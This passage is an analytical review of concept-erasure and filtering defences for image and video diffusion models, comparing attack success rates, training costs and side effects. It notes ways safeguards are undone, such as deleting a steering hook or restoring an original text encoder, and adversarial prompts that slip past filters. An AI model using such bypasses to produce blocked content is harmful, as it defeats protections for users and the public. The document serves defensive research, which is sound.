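|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29% | 28.33% | 0 | 1 | 0.0605 |
| Keyword filter | 45.36% | 19.33% | 0 | 1 | 0.0632 |
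| SAFREE | 39.64% | 16.67% | 0.0379 | 0.1877 | 0.1949 |
| VideoEraser | 43.25% | 15.33% | 0.0377 | 0.111 | 0.2342 |
| T2VShield | 29.73% | 14.96% | 0.0222 | 0.3766 | 0.0612 |
| SafeCA | 23.93% | 13.33% | 0.0316 | 0.3449 | 0.0585 |

SafeCA had the lowest attack success rate on both benchmarks and added only about 0.1 seconds per clip. But its lead over VideoEraser on SafeWatch was slim, at six clips across 300 prompts.

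### Worse clips or different clips

Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local patterns at the same positions in two frames. Identical frames score 1, and the scores on clean prompts are much lower, at 0.11 to 0.34. But like LPIPS, the measure also penalizes harmless changes, such as an equally good dog appearing on the other side of the lawn. Such changes are likely because a small change in an early denoising step can lead to a different clip that fits the prompt just as well.

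Low structural similarity can't establish that quality has fallen without a baseline for how similar two good clips usually are. Researchers could get one by running the unsteered model twice on each clean prompt, with different starting noise, and calculating the similarity between the two clips. If two good clips typically score around 0.2, SAFREE's 0.19 shows only that its clips are different.

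The change between frames is more informative because it doesn't involve the original clip. It measures the perceptual difference between neighbouring frames of the same video, so flicker raises it. SafeCA's score of 0.0585 is about the same as the 0.0605 without a defence. The small improvement isn't meaningful, because the keyword filter's clips scored 0.0632 even though the other two columns show they were identical to the originals. SafeCA's clips therefore seem to be different from the originals but just as smooth.

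SAFREE and VideoEraser scored more than three times as high as the undefended model, which suggests real damage. More movement would also raise the score, but Fan and colleagues found much less movement with VideoEraser on Open-Sora. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but the methods may behave differently on different models. Li and colleagues' neutral-prompt tests provide stronger evidence because they don't depend on matching individual clips. In those tests, FVD was 38% worse with VideoEraser and 45% worse with SAFREE than with unedited Wan2.1.

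SafeCA isn't free of side effects either. Liang and colleagues added its three factors one at a time:

| Version | ASR | Semantic distance | Structural similarity | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factor only | 34.72% | 0.0179 | 0.3312 | 0.0668 |
| First and second | 27.81% | 0.0224 | 0.3375 | 0.0629 |
| All three | 23.93% | 0.0316 | 0.3449 | 0.0585 |

The paper reports that the third factor reduced the semantic distance to 0.0316, but its table shows an increase. Each step made the defence stronger and the clips slightly smoother, but it also moved the content of clean clips further from the originals. The semantic measure compares visual features instead of positions, so this drift is less likely to be a harmless rearrangement. Ratings from people who saw only the prompt and the clip would help show whether users lose anything.

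### What steering gains and loses against weight edits

Steering is much easier to change than an edited model. A provider can adjust its strength, add a concept or withdraw a faulty defence without training anything, and can use different settings for different customers. Steering that activates only on relevant prompts can in principle leave the output for all other prompts unchanged. SAFREE and SafeCA are designed to do this but still alter clean clips, and REINS isn't designed to do it.

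The published results don't show that steering does less damage than editing. FADE, which also relies partly on removable adapters, beat SAFREE and VideoEraser on both erasure and FVD.

The main disadvantage of steering is that a user who has the weights can switch it off. REINS runs as a hook, a short piece of code that changes one layer's output as the model runs. Deleting the hook fully restores the original model and requires no training or technical ingenuity. Kundu and colleagues point out that edited weights aren't permanent either, because light fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept. But fine-tuning requires suitable data, computing time and some skill, so it stops more people than having to delete a hook does.

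Unlike Facchiano's refusal vector, REINS can't simply be written into the weights, because its rescaling depends on the current activations and the steering stops halfway through denoising. This hardly matters for a company that runs the model on its own servers, since its customers can't access the hook that applies the steering.

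## Computing costs and architectural limits

Steering usually slows every generation, while editing the weights requires training once and often adds no time to generation. Which uses less compute depends on how long the training takes and how many images or clips the model will produce. Published training times for erasing one concept from an image model range from two seconds to more than 31 hours. These times exclude the work of adapting a method to a new architecture, which may well take longer than the training.

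### The search for attacks

Zhang and colleagues timed AdvUnlearn's training updates, each of which includes a search for an adversarial input, on a single RTX A6000 GPU. An update took 78.57 seconds with a 30-step search and 12.13 seconds with a one-step search. Each extra step therefore added about 2.3 seconds, and the rest of the update took about 9.8 seconds. By this estimate, the 30-step search takes up about 87% of the training time.

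A full run of 1,000 updates takes about 21.8 hours with the long search and 3.4 hours with the short one, but the short search leaves the model somewhat easier to attack.

Yin and colleagues explain why each step is slow. To test an input, the program needs a noisy image of the concept, which it makes by running the original model part of the way from pure noise to a picture. AdvUnlearn makes a new noisy image at every step of the search. The program must also work backwards through the denoiser to compute how to change the input. Training only the text encoder saves less compute than the encoder's small size suggests, because the denoiser still has to run thousands of times.

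### Why the timings for AdvUnlearn differ

Three later papers timed AdvUnlearn again, and their figures differ by a factor of two. All three also timed ESD, which makes them easier to compare:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 21.8 h (calculated) | 15 h | 19.5 h | 31.23 h |
| ESD | – | 0.7 h | 0.67 h | 1.01 h |
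| AdvUnlearn relative to ESD | – | 21 times | 29 times | 31 times |

Faster hardware can explain the lowest figure. Farashah's team trained on an A100, while Zhang's and Li's teams ran their timings on the slower A6000. ESD took 0.7 hours in Farashah's test and 1.01 hours in Li's. Scaling Zhang's 21.8 hours by the same ratio gives 15.1 hours, almost exactly what Farashah's team reports.

The processor doesn't explain the highest figure, because it was the same type as Zhang's. Li and colleagues applied all the competing methods to the denoiser, not the text encoder, so they probably timed the slower version of AdvUnlearn. That can't be the whole reason, because their attack steps also took longer. They timed the one-step search at 5.43 hours, and the same subtraction as before gives 3.2 seconds per attack step, compared with 2.3 in Zhang's test. The search has to go through the denoiser whichever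 part is being trained, so its steps should take about as long in both versions. Some other difference, perhaps in the software, must have slowed Li's attack steps.

Yin's 19.5 hours consists of 950 minutes of searching and 220 minutes of erasing. The search produced 800 adversarial inputs at 71 seconds each, close to the 69 seconds that Zhang's figures imply for a 30-step search.

All four sets of figures suggest that full adversarial training is slow for concept erasure, taking 20 to 30 times as long as ESD. It still takes far less compute than training a generator. Retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and even 31.23 hours is about 0.02% of that. A company could easily afford it for one concept, but a university group that wants to compare a dozen versions might not be able to.

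### Cheaper training

The next table puts the published times together. They come from different hardware, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Method | Farashah and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2 s | – | – |
| RECE | – | – | 3 s |
| TEA | 5 s | – | – |
| DES | 90 s | – | – |
| GLoCE | 120 s | – | – |
| S-GRACE | – | – | 4 min |
| STEREO | – | – | 40 min |
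| ESD | 0.7 h | 1.01 h | 40 min |
| CPE | – | – | 54 min |
| SPM | 1.2 h | – | – |
| RACE | – | – | 72 min |
| Receler | – | – | 90 min |
| AEGIS | – | 2.01 h | – |
| SalUn | – | 4.34 h | – |
| AdvUnlearn, one-step search | – | 5.43 h | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 15 h | 31.23 h | 19.5 h |

AEGIS trains against attacks but takes only twice as long as ESD. At each update, it improves its adversarial input and its learned target by one step and carries both forward, so the search continues throughout training instead of restarting. In the same test, AdvUnlearn with a one-step search takes 19.5 seconds per update, compared with 7.2 for AEGIS. Most of the difference probably comes from the five retain prompts AdvUnlearn processes at every update, since AEGIS's penalty on weight changes takes almost no time to calculate.

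S-GRACE also saves time by producing only 32 adversarial inputs, compared with 1,000 for RACE. Both methods reuse one noisy image for a whole search and need about two seconds per input, compared with 71 for AdvUnlearn. S-GRACE saves more time by leaving the denoiser out of the erasure stage, which takes 2.8 minutes, compared with 42 for RACE.

TEA trains without the denoiser. Its 250 prompt pairs make eight batches, and training goes through them twice, so it needs only about 16 updates to the encoder and takes five seconds.

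Longer training doesn't reliably make a model more robust. Yin's team attacked models trained not to generate nudity, using learned vectors in place of words. The attack succeeded 57.75% of the time against AdvUnlearn, 59.86% against S-GRACE and 5.63% against STEREO. They write that STEREO's resistance requires significant computation, but their table lists its training time as 40 minutes, the same as ESD's and far below AdvUnlearn's 19.5 hours.

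The fastest edits, such as UCE, seem to be weak, though. *SuMa* reports results for its method built on UCE and on ESD. Attacks with learned vectors succeeded 47% to 54% of the time against the UCE version and 7% to 18% against the ESD version, although images from the UCE version had a better FID.

*SuMa* is slow, which its developers call a key limitation. It needs at least three searches for a vector that restores the concept, each taking 500 steps, and the final edit takes another 500 to 750. The developers ran it on two A100s.

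### What a training time leaves out

Published training times normally cover one successful run. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of their retain term by searching between 0 and 1. Trying ten values with a full run for each would take about nine days on an A6000.

Testing can also take longer than training. Zhang's team generated 10,000 images to calculate FID for each model. At an assumed two seconds per image, that would take 5.6 hours, about 4,000 times as long as training TEA. For the fastest methods, testing fewer versions or using smaller tests would therefore save more computing time than speeding up training further.

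The time for TEA also excludes writing the prompts. A language model wrote them, probably quickly, but someone should check them before using them, because a pair that describes the concept badly would teach the encoder the wrong thing.

### Extra time for each image

Farashah and colleagues also measured how much each method slows generation. Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE take about 1.5 times as long as the unedited model, GLoCE 1.2 times and SPM 1.05 times. UCE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA add no time, because they change existing weights without adding calculations.

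The figure for Safe Latent Diffusion is as expected, because ordinary guidance runs the denoiser twice at each step and Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third run for the unsafe concept.

GLoCE adds a separate module for each erased concept, so its overhead may grow with the number of concepts. Farashah and colleagues don't report how fast, which a provider with many concepts to erase would need to know before choosing GLoCE.

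A simple calculation shows when training becomes cheaper than steering. If training takes $T$ seconds and steering adds $s$ seconds per image, training pays off after

$$n = \frac{T}{s}$$

images. As an illustration, suppose an image takes two seconds and steering adds one. AdvUnlearn's 15 hours are 54,000 seconds, so it becomes cheaper after 54,000 images. AEGIS would pay off after about 7,200 and TEA after five. This assumes that training and generation use equally expensive hardware and that the two defences work equally well, which they usually don't.

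A popular service would produce 54,000 images very quickly, so even slow training would add little to its total computing time. Someone who makes a few hundred images a year would do better with steering or one of the faster edits. How often the list of forbidden concepts changes also matters. With AdvUnlearn, each change might require another 15 hours of training and another 54,000 images to make up for that time. With TEA, such changes hardly matter. Ease of adjustment is therefore a stronger reason for a provider to use steering than any saving in computing time.

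### Video

Steering can add a lot of generation time for video because each clip takes long to generate. VideoEraser needs a third prediction at each step, as Safe Latent Diffusion does, so it should also make generation take about 1.5 times as long. That would add 90 seconds to a CogVideoX clip that takes three minutes, so 15 hours of training would save time overall after 600 clips. Compared with SafeCA, which adds only about 0.1 seconds per clip, the same training would save time only after 540,000 clips.

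FADE trains one adapter per concept. Each takes about four hours to train on one L20 GPU, so the 16 concepts in its main test took about 64 GPU-hours. Storage also grows with the number of concepts, and each active adapter adds calculations in every block at every denoising step. A single shared adapter would need less storage, but in FADE's tests it ruined the clips.

Adding a seventeenth concept might take more than four extra hours. FADE trains each adapter to leave the other erased concepts alone, and the first 16 adapters would not have been trained to do this for the new one. Its developers would also have to recalculate the edit to the keys and values, though that is fast.

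No adversarial training run on a video model has been published, so any estimate of how long the search would take is rough. The CogVideoX clip took three minutes to generate on an H100. If that involved 50 denoising steps with two runs of the denoiser each, each run took about 1.8 seconds. A backward pass through a network typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so one attack step, which needs both, would take about 5.4 seconds. Making a partly denoised clip to test on would take another 90 seconds if the program stops halfway on average.

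| Search in each of 1,000 updates | Estimated time on one H100 |
|---|---|
| 30 steps, with a new clip for every step | 795 hours |
| 30 steps, with one clip for the whole search | 70 hours |
| One step | 27 hours |

These figures are estimates and cover only the search. Five retain prompts per update, each with its own partly denoised clip, would add another 125 hours. AEGIS's penalty on weight changes would avoid that added time.

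So AdvUnlearn's original procedure would occupy one H100 for more than a month per concept. A large company could afford this, but it would make experiments very slow. The one-step version looks practical, so computing time alone doesn't explain why the video literature has no such experiment.

Memory may be the harder problem. To work backwards through a network, the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward run. The Wan clip described earlier has 75,600 tokens. If each token had 5,000 two-byte values, one set of results would take up 756 megabytes. Keeping one set for each of 40 blocks would take about 30 gigabytes, and a real block produces several sets. The program can discard some results and recalculate them later, but this slows every attack step.

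The image methods also differ widely in memory use. During training, ESD keeps two copies of the denoiser in memory, while TEA needs none. According to Farashah and colleagues, DES trains quickly but needs a lot of memory for its large collection of reference prompts.

### Edits that need cross-attention

UCE, RECE and SuMa all edit the weights that turn text vectors into keys and values in cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these layers receive the text encoder's output directly, so the vector for "horse" in a given prompt is the same at every layer, at every denoising step and for every random seed. UCE's formula needs these fixed vectors.

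Such a formula works less well with joint attention, as in Stable Diffusion 3.5, because every block changes the text vectors as well as the image. By the tenth block, the vector for "horse" depends on the noise level and the picture so far, so the developer no longer has one fixed vector to put into the formula. Averaging over many pictures and steps is possible, but the edit would be only approximately right for any particular picture or step.

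FADE still includes such an edit for models with joint attention, but its adapters do most of the erasing. Other methods don't use the formula at all. Farashah and colleagues describe one, EraseAnything, which fine-tunes attention layers in newer transformers, but they object that this again ties the method to one kind of generator.

Experiments on TEA compared it with ten other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but with only two on version 3.5, because most of the training-based methods didn't apply to the newer architecture. Much of what researchers know about the trade-off between robustness and quality therefore comes from a generator that developers have largely stopped using.

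Methods that edit cross-attention can run on SDXL and Wan, which still have those layers, but they won't necessarily work well. The image methods, for example, performed poorly on Wan.

### Models that predict velocity

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Wan also predict velocity instead of noise. This is less of an obstacle, because the losses in AdvUnlearn and AEGIS carry over to velocity prediction much as the ESD loss does.

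There is one complication. In Wan's notation, where $x_0$ is the noise and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean latent), the velocity is

$$v = \frac{x_t - x_0}{t}$$

If two predictions differ by $d$ when expressed as noise, they differ by $d/t$ in size when expressed as velocity. The squared difference is then $1/t^2$ times as large, which is 4 times at $t = 0.5$ and 100 times at $t = 0.1$. A loss copied over unchanged would therefore give far more weight to the noisiest steps. Multiplying it by $t^2$ restores the original balance. This takes one line of code but is easy to overlook, and it isn't obvious that the old balance is best for the new models.

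Li and colleagues designed AEGIS's gradient correction not to depend on the network's structure. In principle it could be used on a transformer, but they tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which both use a U-Net.

### More than one text encoder

Methods that edit the text encoder avoid the problem of joint attention because they don't change the denoiser, but newer generators pose a different difficulty because they have more encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev have two, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three.

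When Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to SDXL, they trained only the smaller of its two text encoders. On the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, S-GRACE reduced the rate of nudity from 11.33% to 5.42%, while ESD reduced it to 10.27%. The CLIP score hardly changed. About half of the nudity may have remained partly because the untrained encoder still passed the original prompt to the denoiser. The team hasn't tested whether training both encoders would help, and they say that the best settings for different concepts and models remain unclear.

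Farashah and colleagues trained three encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5: two versions of CLIP and T5, a much larger language model. In CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector contains information only about that word and the ones before it, while every vector in T5 contains information about the whole prompt. If the concept comes at the end of a sentence, an edit therefore has to correct only the last few vectors in CLIP but all of them in T5.

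T5 needed different settings as well. The team used batches of 8 prompts for T5 and 32 for CLIP, probably because of memory. They set T5's learning rate to twice that of the CLIP encoders for nudity, and multiplied that rate by five for artistic styles. They also changed the balance between the two losses from the one used for version 1.4. These changes aren't difficult, but finding settings that work for each new model may take far more effort than the training.

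### Replacing the edited part

An edit to the text encoder protects an open-weight model only while users keep that encoder. Many generators use standard encoders that anyone can download. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, for example, use the same CLIP and T5 designs. A user can restore the original encoder with a few lines of code, which undoes AdvUnlearn, DES, S-GRACE or TEA because none of them changes the denoiser. This takes less effort than fine-tuning the erased concept back in, and a low attack success rate on prompts does not show that a model can resist it.

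Edits to the denoiser are no safer if the original is already public, because anyone who wants an unedited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can download one. But a developer who is about to release a new model can publish only the edited denoiser and keep the original private. Users would then have to retrain the model to recover the concept. For such a release, a two-hour method like AEGIS would make more sense than the five-second TEA, provided that AEGIS works on the new architecture.

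## Whether the defences carry over to other models and closed systems

Most of the evidence on robust erasure comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Applying these defences to other systems can mean several things. Someone can copy a trained part, such as a text encoder, into another open model, or repeat the training on a different architecture. A company without access to a closed system's weights can put its own safeguards around that system. The provider can also make the model safer before offering it to the public. Good results with one of these approaches are little evidence that the others will work.

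### Copying a text encoder into another model

Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn's text encoder to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then put it into Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen without further training. Version 1.5 is closely related to version 1.4, and the other two are hobbyists' customised versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Generator | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn's encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn's encoder |
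|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

On version 1.5, the encoder reduced the attack success rate by 83%, slightly more than on the model it came from. It reduced the rate by only 48% on Protogen and 32% on DreamShaper, where three in five attacks still succeeded.

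The two customised models were less well protected and also lost more realism. FID rose by 3.8 on Protogen and 4.4 on DreamShaper, compared with 2.4 on version 1.5. The CLIP score fell by about 0.02 on all three.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result on version 1.5 to its similarity to version 1.4. AdvUnlearn's training searches for text vectors that version 1.4's denoiser doesn't turn into nudity. Nothing in the loss makes another denoiser respond to those vectors in the same way, though version 1.5's mostly does. A customised denoiser has learned new associations, so it may well turn some vectors that are harmless in version 1.4 into nudity.

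The higher FID may also come partly from replacing DreamShaper's encoder. If that encoder had been modified, the swap would have discarded those modifications. Putting version 1.4's unedited encoder into DreamShaper would separate this effect from the effect of erasure, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

TEA should depend less on a particular denoiser, because its training never runs one. Farashah and colleagues loaded two of the three encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight generator from Black Forest Labs. FLUX uses the same two encoder designs, a CLIP encoder that supplies one vector summarising the prompt and a T5 encoder that supplies a vector for each word.

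One text-encoder defence, without any training on FLUX, cut the model's average attack success rate over three lists of adversarial prompts from 66.24% to 24.51%, a reduction of 63%. The reduction on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 82%. DES, the other text-encoder method in the test, left FLUX's average at 31.78%.

These figures come from NudeNet. By the more lenient LlavaGuard, the average fell from 26.3% to 5.9%.

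Farashah and colleagues report no FID or CLIP score for FLUX, so the effect on ordinary pictures is unknown. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 the same encoders lowered the CLIP score by 1.12, but FLUX's denoiser could be more or less sensitive to the change.

TEA can transfer only to a model trained with the same original encoder, because a denoiser trained with a different one couldn't use TEA's vectors. Even with the same encoder, a new denoiser may use traces of the concept that TEA's training didn't remove.

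### Repeating the training on another model

Repeating the training on a new architecture can work, but usually less well. More attacks succeeded against TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on version 1.4, and FADE did more damage on three other video backbones than on its original one.

A less successful example comes from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, who did try adversarial training on video models, in a simpler form than AdvUnlearn's. They used 300 ordinary captions with matching clips, and 300 unsafe prompts whose target was a clip showing a warning message. Write $G$ for the generator, $x$ and $v$ for an ordinary prompt and its clip, $x'$ for an unsafe prompt and $v_{\text{safe}}$ for the warning. Training minimises

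$$\mathbb{E}\,L(G(x), v) + \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\tilde x'} L(G(\tilde x'), v_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\tilde x'$ ranges over versions of the unsafe prompt with words replaced. The formula therefore trains the model against the replacement that takes it furthest from the warning. But the paper's description of the search has it keep replacements with a smaller loss, which would be the easier cases. If the description is accurate, the model trained against weaker attacks than the formula implies.

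The results on the two models were very different:

| | CogVideoX, before | CogVideoX, after | Open-Sora, before | Open-Sora, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 55.6% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 34.3% |
| FVD | 474.6 | 1268.0 | 639.1 | 747.1 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.299 | 0.145 | 0.158 | 0.165 |
| Consistency between frames | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.986 |

On CogVideoX, no attack succeeded, but the clips for ordinary prompts were much worse and matched their prompts only half as well. The model may have learned to show something like a steady warning screen whatever the prompt, which would explain both the perfect safety score and the slightly better consistency between frames. On Open-Sora, the same procedure did far less damage, but about a third of the attacks still worked.

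Liang and colleagues conclude that training-based defences are impractical because they take too much compute and damage the model. Their run took about 12 hours on one H100, which a company could easily afford. The damage is a more serious objection, but they tested a basic method that used only 300 ordinary clips to preserve the model's other abilities. On Stable Diffusion, AdvUnlearn's image quality depended heavily on how its developers preserved ordinary output, so a better-designed method might also damage a video model less.

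### T2VShield

Outsiders cannot do any of this training on a closed system. They can only use wrapper defences, which change the prompt or inspect the clip. A company that builds an app on another firm's generator could add one, but anyone who goes directly to the provider would avoid it.

T2VShield, the main defence in the paper by Liang and colleagues, first uses a vision-language model to describe a prompt's literal meaning and the user's probable intent. The model then lists the risky elements, rewrites the prompt without them, and checks the new version.

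To help with the rewriting, T2VShield retrieves examples from a collection of 717 harmful and 143 harmless videos with captions. It measures how similar two examples are by

$$\text{sim} = 0.7\cos(\text{texts}) + 0.3\cos(\text{images})$$

and links a harmful example to a harmless one if the result is above 0.3. With a text similarity of 0.8 and an image similarity of 0.4, for instance, the result is 0.68. For each new prompt, the program finds similar harmful examples and the closest harmless counterpart of each. The rewriting model can then see how an acceptable request differs from a similar unacceptable one.

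After generation, T2VShield's detector examines the clip as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames and in segments of about five. It checks both the frames and a written description of each segment. If either check flags any segment, T2VShield blocks the clip.

T2VShield reduced the attack success rate on three commercial systems. The rate fell from 31.3% to 14.7% on Pika, from 28.7% to 14.2% on Luma, and from 75.5% to 9.1% on Kling. Human ratings gave similar results. The drop on Kling is larger than the reduction of "up to 35%" reported in the abstract because that figure is relative to other defences.

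The retrieved examples seem to help considerably. On Open-Sora, rewriting alone left an attack success rate of 44.7%, and adding the examples reduced it to 29.7%. The choice of rewriting model also matters. With a small model, 33.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with less than 20% for the two largest. The exact level of protection is uncertain because the paper reports the full defence's attack success rate on Open-Sora as 17.2% in one table and 22.4% in another.

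The comparison with simpler output checks is also puzzling. When GPT-4o inspected Kling's finished clips and blocked unsafe ones, the attack success rate fell only from 75.5% to 73.7%. GPT-4o also judged whether attacks had succeeded, so one would expect it to block most of the clips it later counted as harmful.

The T2VShield paper measured the effect on legitimate users only on Open-Sora, using 300 everyday prompts. FVD (lower is better) was 634.5 with the defence and 639.1 without it, and CLIP similarity (higher is better) was 0.163 with it and 0.158 without. Neither score suggests that the defence made clips worse, but they don't measure how often its detector blocks harmless ones.

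Blocking a clip because of a single flagged segment could make false alarms common. Suppose a clip has 20 segments, and each of the two checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments. If the errors were independent, the detector would block 33% of harmless clips. Real errors tend to occur together, so the figure would probably be lower, but it could still be much higher than 1%.

T2VShield also adds about 17 seconds per clip on an H100, less than a tenth of the three minutes CogVideoX took in Chen and Feng's tests.

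### VPA-Guard

Many video generators can animate a picture, and a user can draw an arrow or emoji on it to show what should happen next. *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 452 harmful requests that express their intent through such drawings or through pairs of before-and-after pictures. Filters that read only the text can easily miss that intent.

VPA-Guard, the paper's defence, keeps a database of 42 typical attacks, each with an explanation of why it leads to a harmful video. For a new request, it encodes the picture and the text, finds the most similar attacks, and adds them and their explanations to the generator's prompt. The generator therefore has to recognise the harmful intent itself. If the generator still produces a harmful video, a vision-language model analyses the failure and adds a new entry to the database.

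Sun and colleagues tested it on four commercial systems and measured wrongful refusals with 45 harmless requests that contained the same kinds of drawings. The Wan version they tested is a closed service, unlike the open Wan2.1.

| System | ASR without VPA-Guard | ASR with VPA-Guard | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 100.0% | 50.2% | 13.3% |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6% | 61.2% | 8.9% |
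| Hailuo 2.3 | 81.2% | 44.9% | 13.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8% | 42.2% | 15.6% |

The protection is modest, since between 40% and 60% of the attacks still worked. The average reduction of 44.2% is relative, although the paper describes it as absolute. The absolute reduction is 39.3 percentage points.

Even this may be too favourable. Wan's results for the six kinds of attack, weighted by the number of requests of each kind, average about 58%, not 50.2%. The results would also overstate the protection if the test requests included any of the 42 database entries.

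VPA-Guard worked best against emojis, reducing the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 60.8%. Against drawings that control the camera, the average reduction was only 6.6%, and on Veo the ASR rose from 67.6% to 73.5%.

An automatic harmfulness score fell by 73.4% on average, more than the attack success rate did, which suggests that the clips that got past the defence were less extreme. However, the automatic judge's ratings of finished videos correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.546).

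At the average refusal rate of 12.8%, about one in eight legitimate users would have to rephrase or redraw a request. That would be a serious nuisance in a commercial product, although Sun and colleagues call the rate low. The estimate is also rough. Six refusals out of 45, as on Wan and Hailuo, are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 26%.

It is hard to judge from this test how often VPA-Guard would block harmless requests in practice. All 45 harmless pictures contained drawings, so people who upload plain photographs might see fewer refusals. The paper also doesn't report how many of these 45 requests were refused without VPA-Guard, so the providers' own filters may have caused some of the refusals.

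### TrajShield

A harmless prompt can also lead to a harmful clip, because a video model has to generate what happens next. If the prompt describes two men arguing in a car park, the model may continue the scene into a fight. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed to predict such developments from the text, before generation.

A language model splits the prompt into the fixed setting, the user's general purpose, and a sequence of three states: beginning, middle and end. If the prompt doesn't say how the scene develops, the language model fills in the likely continuation. It then gives each state $k$ three risk scores between 0 and 1: for harmful content in the state itself ($c_k$), for a dangerous change from the previous state ($t_k$), and for where the scene seems to be heading ($p_k$). The overall risk is the highest of these:

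$$r_k = \max(c_k, t_k, p_k)$$

TrajShield rewrites the prompt from the earliest state whose risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If the argument at the beginning scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, its risk is 0.4 and TrajShield leaves it as written. If the middle scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, its risk is 0.8, so the rewriting starts there. The rewrite keeps the men, the car park and the visual style, but might turn the fight into a tense stand-off. If no state's risk exceeds the threshold, TrajShield sends the prompt to the generator unchanged.

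Zou and colleagues tested six systems on 700 plainly unsafe prompts in 14 categories:

| System | ASR without TrajShield | ASR with TrajShield |
|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.00% | 15.64% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.86% | 18.14% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.43% | 17.57% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.86% | 18.29% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.29% | 16.00% |
| Sora 2 | 90.71% | 20.86% |

The systems' rates differed widely without TrajShield but were similar with it, so its rewriting probably determines most of the remaining risk. TrajShield added little or nothing where a system already blocked most requests. The copyright violation rate on Kling and Veo rose from 12% to 14%, a difference of one prompt in 50.

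Existing attack methods did no better than the plain prompts, with success rates between about 6% and 21% against the defended systems. Success also depends on which language model rewrites the prompts. Across five language models, the success rate for gore on Kling ranged from 16% to 42%.

TrajShield hardly changed the clips for 300 everyday prompts. CLIP similarity went from 0.719 to 0.717 on Pixverse, from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo and from 0.715 to 0.716 on Sora, and consistency between frames changed by at most 0.002. On all three systems, ordinary rewriting by a language model left more attacks working (31% to 52%) and lowered both quality measures.

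This is good evidence that TrajShield does little harm to people who want clips of everyday activities. But these prompts raise no safety concerns, so even a cautious rewriter should rarely need to change them. A film-maker may legitimately want to show an argument that turns into a fight, which TrajShield is designed to prevent. The paper doesn't report how often TrajShield alters acceptable requests about conflict, crime or injury. Users would notice a refusal, but they might not realise that the system had changed their prompt.

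### Hardened model or filtered service

Providers have more options than outsiders because they control the whole system. They can filter the training data, fine-tune the model to avoid unsafe content, and classify prompts and finished clips. Liang and colleagues mention prompt filtering and content moderation as typical safeguards in commercial video systems, but do not say how any particular provider uses them.

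A provider that gives its model robust safety training should be able to measure the loss in quality, because it can run the old and new versions on the same prompts with all filters switched off. Outsiders can only compare the finished services, including any filters. The effect of Stability AI's filtering of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 was easier to assess because that model and its predecessor were both public.

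*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four open video models with three closed services on 780 unsafe prompts. Some prompts asked for harmful content directly, and others disguised the intent. The table shows how often each system accepted a request and how often it produced harmful content.

| System | Access | Direct: accepted | Direct: harmful | Disguised: accepted | Disguised: harmful |
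|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 100% | 34% | 100% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 100% | 46% | 100% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 100% | 46% | 100% | 19% |
| Luma | Closed | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Pika | Closed | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Nova Reel | Closed | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |

The open models never refused a prompt. Nova Reel, Amazon's service, had the lowest rate of harmful output, though two of the paper's authors work at Amazon. Pika, also a closed system, had the highest, so a closed system isn't necessarily safer than an open one.

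The refusals show that Luma and Nova Reel have some kind of filter outside the denoiser, because a denoiser always turns noise into a clip. We can't tell from the refusals whether either provider has also hardened the model itself.

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that pass the prompt filter, $h$ the share of those for which the model produces harmful content, and $b$ the share of harmful clips that pass the output filter. Users then receive harmful clips for a share

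$$a \times h \times b$$

of the requests. An unprotected model with $h = 0.8$, behind filters with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, has a rate of 10%. A hardened model with $h = 0.1$ and no filters has the same rate. An outside test measures the product, and it can't recover $h$ unless the other two values are known.

Accounting for refusals gives only limited evidence about whether the closed models themselves were hardened. If the table's harmful rates count refused requests as harmless, then 33% of the direct requests that Luma accepted led to harmful clips, as did 42% for Nova Reel and 55% for Pika, compared with 34% to 46% for the open models. These similar figures give no sign that the closed models were hardened. But the filters had already removed many requests, and the rest may have been easier or harder to turn into harmful clips than the full set given to the open models.

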